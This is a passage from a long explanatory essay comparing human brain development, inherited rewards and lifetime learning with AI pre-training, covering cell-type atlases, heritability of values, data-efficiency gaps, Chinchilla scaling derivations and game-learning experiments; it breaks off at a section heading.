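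This argument is convincing for the cerebellum but less so for the cortex. One commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that connections between layers of the cortex are not random, and that neurons in the visual cortex respond to lines at particular angles even in animals that have never seen anything. Byrnes can attribute this to learning before birth, and he mentions retinal waves as a possible source of training data. But this reply makes his hypothesis harder to test, because it could explain almost any ability of a newborn's cortex. Refuting the hypothesis would require finding useful cortical activity in an animal whose cortex had no earlier activity to learn from.

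Byrnes says he is confident mostly because he has assumed the hypothesis for years and it kept leading to satisfying explanations. Other people can't easily check that. He isn't sure how many neuroscientists agree with him, and he expects most evolutionary psychologists to disagree. He also criticises Zador's 2019 paper for discussing learning and innateness as if the same answer applied to the whole brain.

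### Concepts without an address

A fixed detector can respond to a dark shape overhead, but people also care about debt, reputation and whether their friends are angry with them. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Alex Turner (2022) explains why a genome could not easily attach value to such things directly.

Turner considers an engineer who wants to build an AI that values trees. The AI will probably learn a concept of a tree, but the engineer can't write code in advance that reads that concept, because nobody knows before training which circuits will represent it. Similarly, the genome can't connect the neurons that will represent death to a fear circuit, because their position depends on what the person learns. Turner infers that the genome also can't directly specify a circuit that detects thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner or someone's higher status.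 It can specify a circuit that detects something like a cute face from the signals of cells in the retina, because those cells have predictable positions.

Turner and Byrnes argue that the genome could not find a learned concept by location alone, even if such concepts form in predictable places, as face patches and language areas do. Turner points out that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently, so a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it. Yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does. According to Byrnes, even if everyone's concept of death formed in the same cubic millimetre of cortex, the genome would still have to specify the right cells among tens of thousands.

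Turner's conclusion requires only that learning determines where concepts end up, so the cortex need not start out random. Turner's estimate of the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events went from 4% to 8% to 3%, so it is best read as a rough judgement.

Turner's argument rules out one way genes could influence what people value, namely a built-in connection from a learned concept to a reward. It leaves open how evolution could have achieved the same effect by other means. Turner accepts that genes help to build the whole adult brain, including all its concepts.

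### How a flinch could find the word "spider"

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, thinks Byrnes has found such a mechanism. He explained it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, using fear of spiders as an example. The steps are as follows:

1. A crude detector in the superior colliculus responds to anything small, dark and high in contrast that moves quickly towards the body.
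2. The detector activates neurons in the hypothalamus or brainstem that make the person flinch. They also send a negative reward.
3. A group of neurons in the amygdala learns to predict the flinch. Its input includes everything the cortex currently represents, and its training signal is whether a flinch follows.
4. The person's concept of a spider is often active just before a flinch, so the predictor comes to rely on the neurons that represent it.
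5. Later, someone says "There's a spider on your back." The word activates the same concept, the predictor responds, and the person is frightened without having seen anything.

A simple learning rule is enough for the third and fourth steps. Let *x*ᵢ be the activity of neuron *i* in the cortex and *w*ᵢ the strength of its connection to the predictor, so that the prediction is *p* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. Let *f* be 1 if a flinch follows shortly afterwards and 0 if it doesn't. After each event, the connections change by

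Δ*w*ᵢ = η(*f* − *p*)*x*ᵢ,

where η again sets the speed of learning. If a flinch comes as a surprise, every neuron that was active beforehand gains influence over the predictor. Neurons that were active by coincidence lose it again on other occasions, when no flinch follows.

This avoids Turner's problem because the genome doesn't have to specify which neurons will represent spiders. It only has to specify where the flinch signal comes from, where the predictor is, and that the predictor receives input from a large part of the cortex. All of these have fixed positions. The predictor then learns to respond to the neurons that represent spiders, wherever they are.

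Marblestone suggests that the brain has a predictor for every steering signal that matters, such as being about to taste salt, to laugh or to meet a friend. Another of his examples is the embarrassment he might feel at the thought that the AI researcher Yann LeCun was listening to him describe LeCun's theory badly. Evolution could not have prepared anyone for LeCun or for podcasts, but in Byrnes's theory, built-in circuits recognise a few rough signs of status or disapproval, and a predictor learns which of a person's concepts go with them.

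The mechanism is plausible, and part of it has good support in flies. Marblestone notes that particular dopamine signals in the fly brain train particular groups of neurons to associate smells with food or harm. The theory is much more speculative for social emotions. A flinch has an obvious trigger, but nobody has shown what the rough signs of high status are or which cells detect them. The learning rule above also implies that a word should lose its effect if people keep hearing it without flinching, so lasting fears need further explanation. Marblestone calls the theory "very speculative" and says it is hard to name the exact next experiment.

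### What the cell atlases found

Marblestone's main new evidence comes from atlases of the brain's cells. To make one, researchers measure which genes are active in each of millions of cells, then group cells with similar patterns into candidate cell types.

Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, sorted about 4 million cells from mouse brains into 338 subclasses and, at the finest level, 5,322 clusters, of which 5,205 consist of neurons. The upper part of the brain, which includes the cortex, has fewer types of neuron than the lower part, which includes the hypothalamus, but its types differ more from one another. A second mouse atlas, *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (2023), also reports remarkably high diversity in the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus.

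The human brain seems to follow the same pattern. *Transcriptomic diversity of cell types across the adult human brain* (Siletti et al., 2023) reports 461 clusters, divided into 3,313 subclusters, among more than 3 million cell nuclei from three donors. The two teams used different methods, so the lower total doesn't mean that people have fewer cell types than mice. Neurons were especially diverse in the midbrain and hindbrain. Kimberly Siletti told Axios that her team was "a bit surprised" to find many more neuron types in the brainstem and hypothalamus than in the cortex (*New brain map reveals thousands of cell types*, 2023).

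In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), Fei Chen and Evan Macosko argue that Byrnes's theory explains this pattern. A bigger cortex needs more copies of the same cells, just as a bigger language model needs more weights but hardly any more code. A new reflex, however, needs its own circuit. For example, swallowing requires dozens of head muscles to contract in the right order while the animal isn't breathing in, and the circuit that controls this is of little use for anything else. Chen and Macosko report that as the number of neurons grows, the number of neuron types rises slowly in learning regions but quickly in steering regions.

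Their paper isn't independent support for the theory, because they credit Byrnes with inspiring it and helping them write it, and they thank Marblestone. But they cite more direct evidence that particular cells produce particular drives. In rodents, stimulating specific groups of cells can cause thirst, itching or nausea. Electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has made human patients feel despair or shame, although an electrode affects far more than one type of cell.

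### From cell types to wiring

Molecular tags guide growing nerve fibres to their targets. Making different tags requires different active genes, so neurons with their own built-in connections will probably appear as separate types in a cell atlas. Marblestone therefore infers that a region with many types of neuron has a lot of built-in wiring. The retina shows that this inference can work, since it has dozens of types of neuron in precise circuits, and many of these types each detect one particular thing.

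However, the atlases don't show which cells connect to which. Neurons can also differ in ways other than their connections, such as which hormones they respond to or where in the embryo they came from. Siletti and colleagues found that their clusters mostly followed the cells' developmental origins. Some genes also become more or less active depending on what a neuron has recently been doing.

The counts depend on how finely researchers divide the cells. *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy* reports that an early study of one family of neurons in the cortex found three types, a later one found six, and the number then kept doubling or tripling from one study to the next. This matters less when comparing regions within a single atlas, because the same method applies to all of them. Even then, the result depends on the measure, since the lower part of the mouse brain has more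 types of neuron, but the types in the upper part differ more from one another.

A small number of cell types also doesn't show that a region starts without content. In Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments, ten-bit labels were enough to specify useful connections among hundreds of units. The cortex could similarly guide its wiring with gradual differences in a few molecules, which an atlas might record as variation within one cell type. The cortex isn't perfectly uniform, either. Jorstad and colleagues (2023) compared eight areas of human cortex and found some types of neuron only in the primary visual area.

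The atlases fit Byrnes's theory well, and someone who expected most of the detailed wiring that evolved to be in the cortex would not have predicted them. They support the claim that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialised circuits much more strongly than the claim that the cortex starts out blank.

### The cost of a reward

Patel suggested to Marblestone that rewards could explain how such a small genome can build such a capable brain. A reward function can be a single line of Python, and a thousand such lines take up very little space. In a 2022 online discussion, Byrnes similarly estimated that describing the brain's reward circuits might take thousands of lines of informal code, while describing everything an adult likes or wants might take millions or billions.

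Ten thousand lines of 50 eight-bit characters take up 500 KB. That is less than 1% of the 63 to 83 MB of constrained DNA in the human genome, and it would fit within Worden's limit of just over 1 MB for the design of any animal's brain. Worden's limit for the past two million years is only about a kilobyte, which would hold about twenty lines, so any uniquely human rewards would have to be mostly adjustments to rewards that other apes already had.

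But counting lines of code understates how much the genome has to specify. A line such as "if a spider approaches, flinch" is short only because other code recognises the spider and moves the muscles. The genome has to specify the detector and the muscle commands too. Patel raised this objection himself, noting that fear, love and much else would need to connect to the Steering Subsystem's visual system. Marblestone agreed that this is complicated and said it is a reason to expect much of the brain's share of the genome to specify the Steering Subsystem.

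The number of cell types gives another rough estimate. A table recording whether each of the mouse's 5,205 neuron clusters connects to each of the others would have about 27 million yes-or-no entries. It would take up 3.4 MB, around 5% of the constrained DNA in the human genome. The table leaves out the strength of each connection and the instructions for producing each type of cell. But most pairs of types never meet, so a genome would need far less space than the full table. The genome therefore has room for built-in wiring between types.

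None of this measures how much of the genome specifies instincts and rewards. When Patel asked how much DNA the Steering Subsystem takes, Marblestone answered "I don't know." He suggested counting the genes that distinguish its cell types and comparing them with the genes that distinguish areas of cortex. This would be difficult because the same genes have many functions, and it wouldn't show what each circuit rewards. Mineault and colleagues propose working out the brain's loss and reward functions, but they describe many of their research proposals as embryonic. Until someone does this work, the claim that rewards take little DNA to specify rests on analogies with computer code.

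It's also uncertain how much of a mind rewards could explain. In *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, Marblestone recalls proposing in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. He told Patel that these might switch on at different stages of development, like a curriculum. That would give the genome more influence over what an animal learns than simple rewards such as food and pain would. Byrnes likewise thinks babies have built-in mechanisms that draw their attention to faces and speech. These could explain part of a child's drive to communicate, although the evidence from monkeys raised without faces is mixed. Neither proposal explains why children learn rules about phrases easily, which is more likely to depend on how the cortex learns than on rewards.

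### Inherited differences in the cortex

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2022) objects to this whole approach in *The heritability of human values*. He criticizes shard theory, an account of human values by Turner and Quintin Pope that assumes, as Byrnes does, that most of the brain learns from scratch. Miller considers the theory close to the old idea of the mind as a blank slate.

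One of his objections is that genes affect the entire cortex, not just the regions below it. Brain scans of relatives show that genetic differences partly explain why people differ in the connections among 39 regions of cortex and in how well insulated their nerve fibres are. Byrnes replied that this is consistent with his view that the large-scale wiring of the cortex is mostly or entirely innate, and that only the fine detail within each area starts out random. Similarly, in an untrained convolutional network, engineers have decided which layers connect to which, but the weights are still random. Brain scans can't settle the disagreement because they show bundles of fibres, not individual synapses.

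Miller also argues that learning and evolved design are not really alternatives. He cites the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who pointed out that a genome can leave out whatever the environment reliably supplies, like the short program that calls a large library. Lungs, for example, need air of roughly the right composition and pressure to grow properly, but nobody says they learn their structure from the air. Miller worries that once researchers label something as learned, they stop asking what it evolved to do.

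This is a fair warning about the word "learned", but a brain that uses reliable features of the world could still work in very different ways. The superior colliculus keeps its maps of sights, sounds and eye movements aligned, and it can correct them if an animal wears glasses that shift its view. Byrnes guesses that this takes about eight adjustable numbers. Experience only calibrates such a circuit for its one job, whereas a cortex with trillions of adjustable connections could learn entirely new skills, such as reading. Byrnes accepts that the brain contains many calibrated circuits, so he disagrees with Miller mainly over whether the cortex contains them too.

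### What heritability measures

Miller's main evidence is that people's values are heritable. He cites a 2015 analysis of 2,748 papers on twins, covering 17,804 traits, which found an average heritability of 0.49. Political, religious and moral attitudes are also moderately heritable, and growing up in the same family often has little effect on them. Miller thinks this is hard to reconcile with a theory in which people inherit only a few crude rewards and learn the rest.

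Heritability is a ratio of variances,

*h*² = *V*_G / *V*_P,

where *V*_P is the total variance of a trait in a study and *V*_G is the part that goes with genetic differences. Suppose genes and surroundings each contribute 50 units of variance. The heritability is then 50/100, or 0.5. If everyone's surroundings became more alike, so that they contributed only 10 units, the heritability would rise to 50/60, or 0.83, although nobody had inherited anything different.

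Heritability therefore can't measure how much information people inherit. A circuit that everyone shares adds nothing to heritability, even if it takes a megabyte of DNA to specify, and the same is true of having one head. But a single DNA letter that made some people more sensitive to a reward could produce high heritability, even though the two versions differ by only one bit. Miller acknowledges that behaviour genetics explains variation between people, not how traits develop.

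A trait can also be heritable without any genes specific to it. Miller co-authored a study on the heritability of talking and texting on smartphones, which humans did not evolve to do. If some people text more because of their genes, those genes presumably affect something more general, such as how rewarding they find company.

Byrnes explains the heritability of values in much the same way. People inherit slightly different reward functions, so they learn to like different things. This could also explain Miller's finding that heritability often rises with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. As people gain more choice over their surroundings, their inherited preferences have more opportunity to show. Byrnes gives the example of a girl whose inherited rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but who never hears any as a child. She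 can adopt them only after she has met more people and read more widely.

Heritability counts against any theory in which everybody has identical rewards and only experience makes people differ, but neither Byrnes nor Pope holds such a theory. Pope expects genes to explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, values included, and says that shard theory is about how genes influence people, not how much. Byrnes also thinks that the reward function changes as people mature, for example at puberty, so genes can go on affecting values long after birth. Twin studies can't distinguish his theory from Miller's, because both predict heritable values. Researchers would need to find out whether genes affect values by changing the rewards that come from below the cortex or by building particular preferences into the cortex itself.

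## People and models learning new skills: what the data gap shows

If people inherit useful rewards or assumptions about the world, they should need less experience to learn something than a network that starts without them. They do seem to need far less, at least to learn language. Two essays from 2026 give conflicting explanations.

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that people are much better learners than models and that evolution can't explain the gap. Samuel Knoche argues in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, on the online forum LessWrong, that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, because people start with more knowledge, take in more through their senses and have brains that are larger networks. The evolution-as-pre-training view depends on something like Knoche's answer being right and on evolution supplying much of the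 head start.

### Counting words

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, this comes to

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words,

which he rounds to 200 million tokens. He puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference "close to a million fold". For *DeepSeek-V4*, with its 33 trillion tokens, the ratio is about 165,000.

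*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives a lower figure for people, 10 to 100 million words by adolescence. It treats all such comparisons as rough illustrations because web text is very different from speech to a child. But even a tenfold error would leave a very large gap.

The ratio exaggerates how badly models learn, because they also learn law, chemistry and dozens of languages from their trillions of tokens, which is more than any one person knows. On English grammar alone, the BabyLM models scored within a few points of people after training on 100 million words.

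Children and language models also differ in how their vocabularies grow with the amount of language they hear or read. Frank found that models get constant proportional returns on new data, even when their training text is speech to children. Children's returns increase, so they learn more efficiently from words they hear later than from those they heard earlier. Frank suggests this as a possible explanation for the data gap. This increase doesn't fit easily with the idea that children are efficient only because of what they have at birth, although a brain that matures on an inherited schedule could also cause it.

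### Counting what the senses deliver

Children learn from much more than words. Knoche estimates the visual part from measurements of guinea pig retinas, which imply that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. The second eye sees mostly the same scene, so it adds only 20%. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds by the age of twelve, which gives

1.2 × 10⁷ bits per second × 2 × 10⁸ seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits,

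or 300 terabytes. A text corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, a twelve-year-old has received 15 times as much data as a frontier model. Figures that Yann LeCun used in 2024, extended to the same age, give a ratio of 170, partly because he assumed eight times as much information per nerve fibre.

However, the calculation treats text and vision differently. Four bits per token is roughly the information left in a text after removing everything that a good model could predict. The retinal figure still includes a lot that a child could predict, such as a bedroom wall that looks the same every morning. Knoche acknowledges this redundancy, and removing it would lower the ratio, perhaps by a lot.

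Patel puts everything a person senses by adulthood at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. A hundred billion would be about 260 tokens per waking second, while the retinal estimate, at 4 bits per token, is 3 million per second. The two essays therefore differ by a factor of around ten thousand on how much a person takes in. Neither number measures how much of the signal the brain can learn from, which is the quantity that matters.

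Blind people provide better evidence than either estimate. Patel points out that they lack the visual stream but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Steven Byrnes made a similar point in a comment on Knoche's essay, guessing, without checking, that sight and hearing supply more than 99.5% of sensory data. If that is right, a child who could never see or hear would get at most about 1.2 × 10¹³ bits by the age of twelve. That is about a thirteenth of the text corpus, while a child who can see and hear gets 15 times the corpus. Yet deafblind people can have nearly the same general ability as other people.

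This makes it unlikely that the quantity of sensory data explains much of the gap. The kind of data could still matter, because children also learn about objects, space and other people through touch and movement. And Helen Keller, the best-known deafblind person, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. Patel also claims that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens. That is doubtful for children whose parents sign to them all day, because signs are words too.

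### How much data a larger network would save

The brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, while Patel estimates that frontier models have about 5 trillion weights. Knoche thinks this difference in size explains part of the gap, since larger networks need less data to reach the same loss. Patel replies that even an infinitely large network would need only about ten times less data. His figure comes from a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, after training more than 400 language models:

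*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ.

Here *L* is the loss after pre-training, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. The formula is known as the Chinchilla law, after a model the same team trained.

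The cost of training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. For a fixed budget, the best split is the one where raising *N* by one percent and lowering *D* by one percent makes no difference to the loss. This happens when

α*A*/*N*ᵅ = β*B*/*D*ᵝ.

The penalty for size is then β/α times the penalty for data, so the two together come to (1 + β/α)*B*/*D*ᵝ. Now suppose the network becomes infinitely large. The penalty for size disappears, and the network can reach the same loss with a smaller number of tokens, *D*₀, for which

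*B*/*D*₀ᵝ = (1 + β/α)*B*/*D*ᵝ.

Rearranging gives

*D*/*D*₀ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, unlimited model size would reduce the data needed by a factor of 8.5. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected constants, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give a factor of 7.1. Both reductions are small compared with a data gap of 100,000.

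The result depends on the starting point. A small network trained on far more data than is optimal is limited mostly by its size, so it would gain more from growing. If its penalty for size were five times its penalty for data, the corrected constants would give about a 130-fold saving. This applies to self-driving cars, whose network must run on a computer in the vehicle. Knoche notes that Tesla's current hardware has 16 GB of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each. The brain has thousands of times more synapses than that.

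### Why the formula may not apply to brains

A person with 100 trillion synapses who takes in 200 million tokens gets two tokens per million synapses, while the compute-optimal ratio for language models is about 20 tokens per weight. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula failed for five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight, and the brain's ratio is about 200,000 times lower than that. Those five runs had unusually high losses, so they don't suggest that extreme size helps more than the formula predicts.

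The formula also assumes that size and data affect the loss independently. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that they interact, and that the Chinchilla law makes its largest errors when one is very large relative to the other. Their version raises the sum of the two penalties to a power *k*:

*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ)ᵏ.

The argument from size still fails with this formula. Two networks have the same loss whenever the sums inside the brackets are equal, so *k* drops out and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. The constants fitted to the two main sets of training runs give savings of 7.7 and 2.7.

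Direct experiments have also found modest savings. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained networks on only 200 million tokens of web text, which is also Patel's figure for a person's whole youth. With ordinary settings, increasing the networks' size eventually made them worse, because they overfitted. They kept improving with size when trained with much stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Extrapolated to infinite size, this method would match a standard one trained on 2.29 times as much data. Averaging the predictions of many such networks raised the estimate to 5.17 times. The best measured result, from five networks of 1.4 billion weights each, was 3.75 times.

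The measured saving in training data depends on the comparison. *q0* (2026) reports that models trained on 100 million tokens matched the accuracy, averaged over three simple tests, of a reference model trained on 12 to 16 times as many. But Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tried repeating and paraphrasing the text with networks of up to 600 million weights, and found that replacing data with computation brings smaller returns as models grow.

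These results all concern networks that learn in much the same way. The brain could follow a different curve because it has a different learning rule or better inductive biases, as Patel concludes. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes something in between, that extremely large networks could generalise as people do if they trained at very high learning rates on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets. Like the brain, such networks would have many connections and learn from little data.

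Loss is also a poor measure of what people know. Knoche notes that language models from 2022 were already better than people at predicting the next word. Someone with a normal education therefore never reaches the loss of a modern model, however many words they read. This means the formula can't be used to estimate how much data a model would need to match that person's understanding.

### Childhood as pre-training

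A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Patel says even counting 16 years of experience with moving objects, the teenager has used a thousand to ten thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. Knoche counts those years as part of the training and says that people "are fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run".

In this comparison, childhood is the pre-training. That would explain why adults learn quickly, but not how children learn from so little language. Evolution must still contribute something, or children must have a better learning method than models do.

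Byrnes suggested a fairer test, in which engineers let an existing algorithm explore virtual worlds and watch videos for the equivalent of 18 years, then give it 30 hours at the wheel. He argues that if a head start were all that mattered, this would work, and someone would have done it by now because it would be much easier than what the car companies do. Knoche agrees that some algorithmic ideas are missing but puts more weight on the limited memory in cars. Knoche gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing system, EfficientZero V2, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

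EfficientZero V2 learns to predict what will happen in a game and practises on its own predictions. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human reference score on 15 of 26 Atari games, according to Knoche's essay. But in Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for people. Byrnes objects that imagined practice should count as data when comparing machines with people, because someone replaying a game in their head isn't taking in much else.

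### Games without the usual clues

A new video game is a good test of how much people rely on what they already know. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built one in which a figure has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. They then redrew it to hide different clues, without changing the rules or layout. A separate group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

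| What changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replaced recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures hid where the figure could stand or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects looked misleading, such as coins for the monster | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textures hid surfaces, and no two platforms or ladders matched | 7.6 | 14.8 |
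| Decoy blocks hid which places held an object | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues disappeared at once | 20 | 40 |

Without any of the clues, people moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the experimenters raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Because of these dropouts, the 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty. Rotating the game so that things fell sideways, or reversing the controls, raised the time to only about three minutes.

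Changing how the game looks shouldn't affect a learning algorithm that lacks such knowledge. Dubey and colleagues tested this with a smaller game and a reinforcement learning agent that sought out surprising events. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces were usable made no significant difference to the agent. But when similar things no longer looked alike, it needed nearly twice as many actions, probably because a form of the assumption that similar things look alike is built into its convolutional network.

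The results support Knoche's claim that people's speed depends heavily on prior knowledge, but they don't show that it depends on nothing else. In the smaller game that the agent played, people needed about 3,000 actions with familiar pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the agent needed about 4 million for either. Changing the pictures reduced the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. Even with unfamiliar pictures, the players still had a lot of other knowledge, such as that things fall, arrow keys move a figure and games have goals.

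### Which of the players' assumptions were inherited

All the players had been learning about the world since childhood, and most had presumably played other video games, so the experiment can't separate inherited assumptions from learned ones. Some of what they knew must have been learned, because keys and ladders are too recent for people to have evolved knowledge of them.

The more general assumptions could be inherited. Dubey and colleagues compare their results with studies of infants. By about two months, babies expect objects to move as connected wholes, and at three to five months they group things by similarity. They can't tell a step they can walk down from a cliff until about 18 months, and they recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. The assumptions that appear earliest in infants mattered most in the game.

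One would expect this order if people inherit a rough idea of objects and learn the rest, but also if babies learn the most common regularities first, because every waking hour provides evidence that objects hold together. Controlled rearing, as in the chick experiments, is a better way to tell these explanations apart. A tendency to explore whatever stands out would take little DNA to specify, but nobody has shown that the adult players inherited theirs.

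Strong assumptions can also hurt performance. In one simple game, players saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her. They missed rewards hidden in empty parts of the screen, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A program with the assumptions built in

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) gave knowledge to a program, EMPA, instead of taking it away from people. EMPA is built to assume that a game consists of types of object, that things happen when objects touch, and that some objects chase or avoid others. It also assumes that the player wins or loses when the number of some kind of object reaches zero.

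EMPA searches for the rules that best explain its observations, and it chooses actions partly to gather more evidence. If its observations don't include a blue block touching a red one, it plans moves to bring them together. Once it has a likely set of rules, it tests moves in its own simulation of the game.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, each played by 20 people. Coloured blocks represented all the objects, so neither the people nor the program could recognise a key or a monster. They measured efficiency as

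(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken).

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. A standard deep reinforcement learning system, DDQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

EMPA's assumptions make the games much easier to learn. With ten types of object, its language can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games, but identifying one of them takes only about 125 bits of information, which a few hundred well-chosen actions could plausibly provide. DDQN has to learn which actions are worthwhile from rewards alone, and it may get no reward for thousands of steps.

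The comparison favours EMPA because the designers wrote the games in the same language that EMPA uses to describe them. EMPA also receives a list of objects and their positions, so it never has to find them in an image. The paper leaves open whether the approach would work in worlds that match its assumptions less well. Versions of EMPA that had the same knowledge of objects but explored at random or lacked parts of the planner failed on many more games, so some of its advantage comes from how it chooses actions.

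Evolution could explain much of the data gap by passing on good assumptions, even though the genome is too small to contain the equivalent of a trained model. The genome's size, Patel's main reply to the evolutionary explanation, therefore doesn't settle the matter. EMPA has no trained weights, only a program and a short list of assumptions, yet it needs hundreds or thousands of times less experience than DDQN on many games. McCoy and Griffiths' network similarly needed far fewer examples once it had a prior that might fit in a few thousand bits. Inheriting good assumptions would fit the evolution-as-design or in-between view. Tsividis and colleagues describe people's assumptions as products of "evolution, development and culture" and don't try to separate the three.

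### The cost of one more skill

Patel's second argument doesn't depend on where people start. He says pre-trained models learn new things less efficiently than people do, which shouldn't happen if pre-training only makes up for what evolution gave people. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, whereas AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill. In reinforcement learning, the model may also attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times.

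The spending shows what companies choose to buy, which may be more than a model needs to become competent. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) tests that need more directly. The experimenters trained models while withholding the answers for one skill, such as how to move in chess when in check. When they restored the answers at the stage of general training where models normally pick up the skill, these models needed 30% as many tokens to learn it as a model starting from random weights. The figures were 24% for web text and 38% for a chemical notation for molecules.

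The models had learned something relevant to the missing skill. When the experimenters scrambled the labels of the moves in a fixed way, the same models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the true one. Still, a three- or fourfold saving is small compared with the difference between an adult and a newborn, who could hardly learn chess. These results support Patel's view, although they come from much smaller models than those he discusses.

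Models also need many examples to learn more practical skills. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights to use software tools. The model's scores were still rising after thousands of examples. 1,000 better examples helped as much as 3,400 from another dataset. Both are far fewer than the "millions of practice tasks" in Patel's essay, but more than most people would need to learn how to use a tool.

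Kim and colleagues show that some of the training data companies use is unnecessary. They continued training a model with 3 billion weights on mathematical text. Eight copies each went over the same 4 billion tokens several times, and together they averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single copy trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. So one skill took about 18 times less data when the experimenters tried to save data. But 4 billion tokens is still 20 times Patel's estimate of all the language a person takes in by adulthood.

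In-context learning is the best evidence against Patel's second argument. *Learning by Doing* (2026) gave current models written "skills", instructions that an automated system had compiled from records of successful attempts at similar tasks, without changing the models' weights. With the skills, GPT-6 Luna's pass rate at its lowest reasoning effort rose from 50.3% to 72.8% on AppWorld scenarios, which involve operating everyday apps. On a set of business tasks, it scored 37.9% with the skills at its lowest effort, compared with 33.3% without them at its highest. On a third set, though, extra reasoning helped more than the skills did.

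The model's use of written instructions looks much like a person reading a manual. Both require a great deal of earlier training, and after that training a few pages were enough for the model. However, the instructions mostly combine things the model can already do, and someone or something had to make the successful attempts first. With practice, a person can eventually work without the manual, but the model needs the text again for every new task unless further training builds the skill into its weights.

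In these experiments, a pre-trained model that learns by updating its weights needs only somewhat less data than a model trained from scratch. If pre-training gave a model everything that evolution gives a child, it should need little data. Pre-training seems to let a model use new information quickly, but not retain it as efficiently. This is more consistent with the in-between view than with the idea that a pre-trained model and a newborn are at the same stage.

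## Proposals for matching evolution and lifetime learning to the stages of training

If a pre-trained model and a newborn are not at the same stage, pre-training must correspond to something else in biology, or to nothing. Several well-known researchers have given widely different answers about what it corresponds to. They disagree partly about biology and partly about whether two processes must work alike to be comparable or only serve the same purpose.

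### Evolution as a kind of training

In 2019 Zador suggested that "supervised evolution" would be "just as accurate (or inaccurate)" a name as "supervised learning", the engineers' term for training a network on labelled examples. He argued that most of the data behind an animal's behaviour reached it through natural selection, not through its own senses. Neither name is fully accurate in his view, because he thinks training a network plays the role of both evolution and learning.

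Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, comes closer to the popular comparison. "Pretraining is our crappy evolution," he wrote in the October 2025 post *Animals vs Ghosts*. He argues that billions of weights need a rich training signal, and that nobody is going to rerun evolution, but the internet offers a huge number of documents. In his view, predicting them solves the "cold start problem" of having nothing to build on, and developers can then fine-tune the model with methods such as reinforcement learning.

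Karpathy defended the idea that month in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*. He cited the newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes, and said that evolution must have some way of encoding a brain's weights in DNA. Patel objected that the genome is far too small for this, and that evolution seems closer to finding the learning algorithm. Karpathy agreed that DNA doesn't store the weights and that inherited learning algorithms are part of the explanation. He kept only the claim that pre-training, like evolution, provides a starting point with some knowledge and intelligence built in.

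### Evolution as engineering

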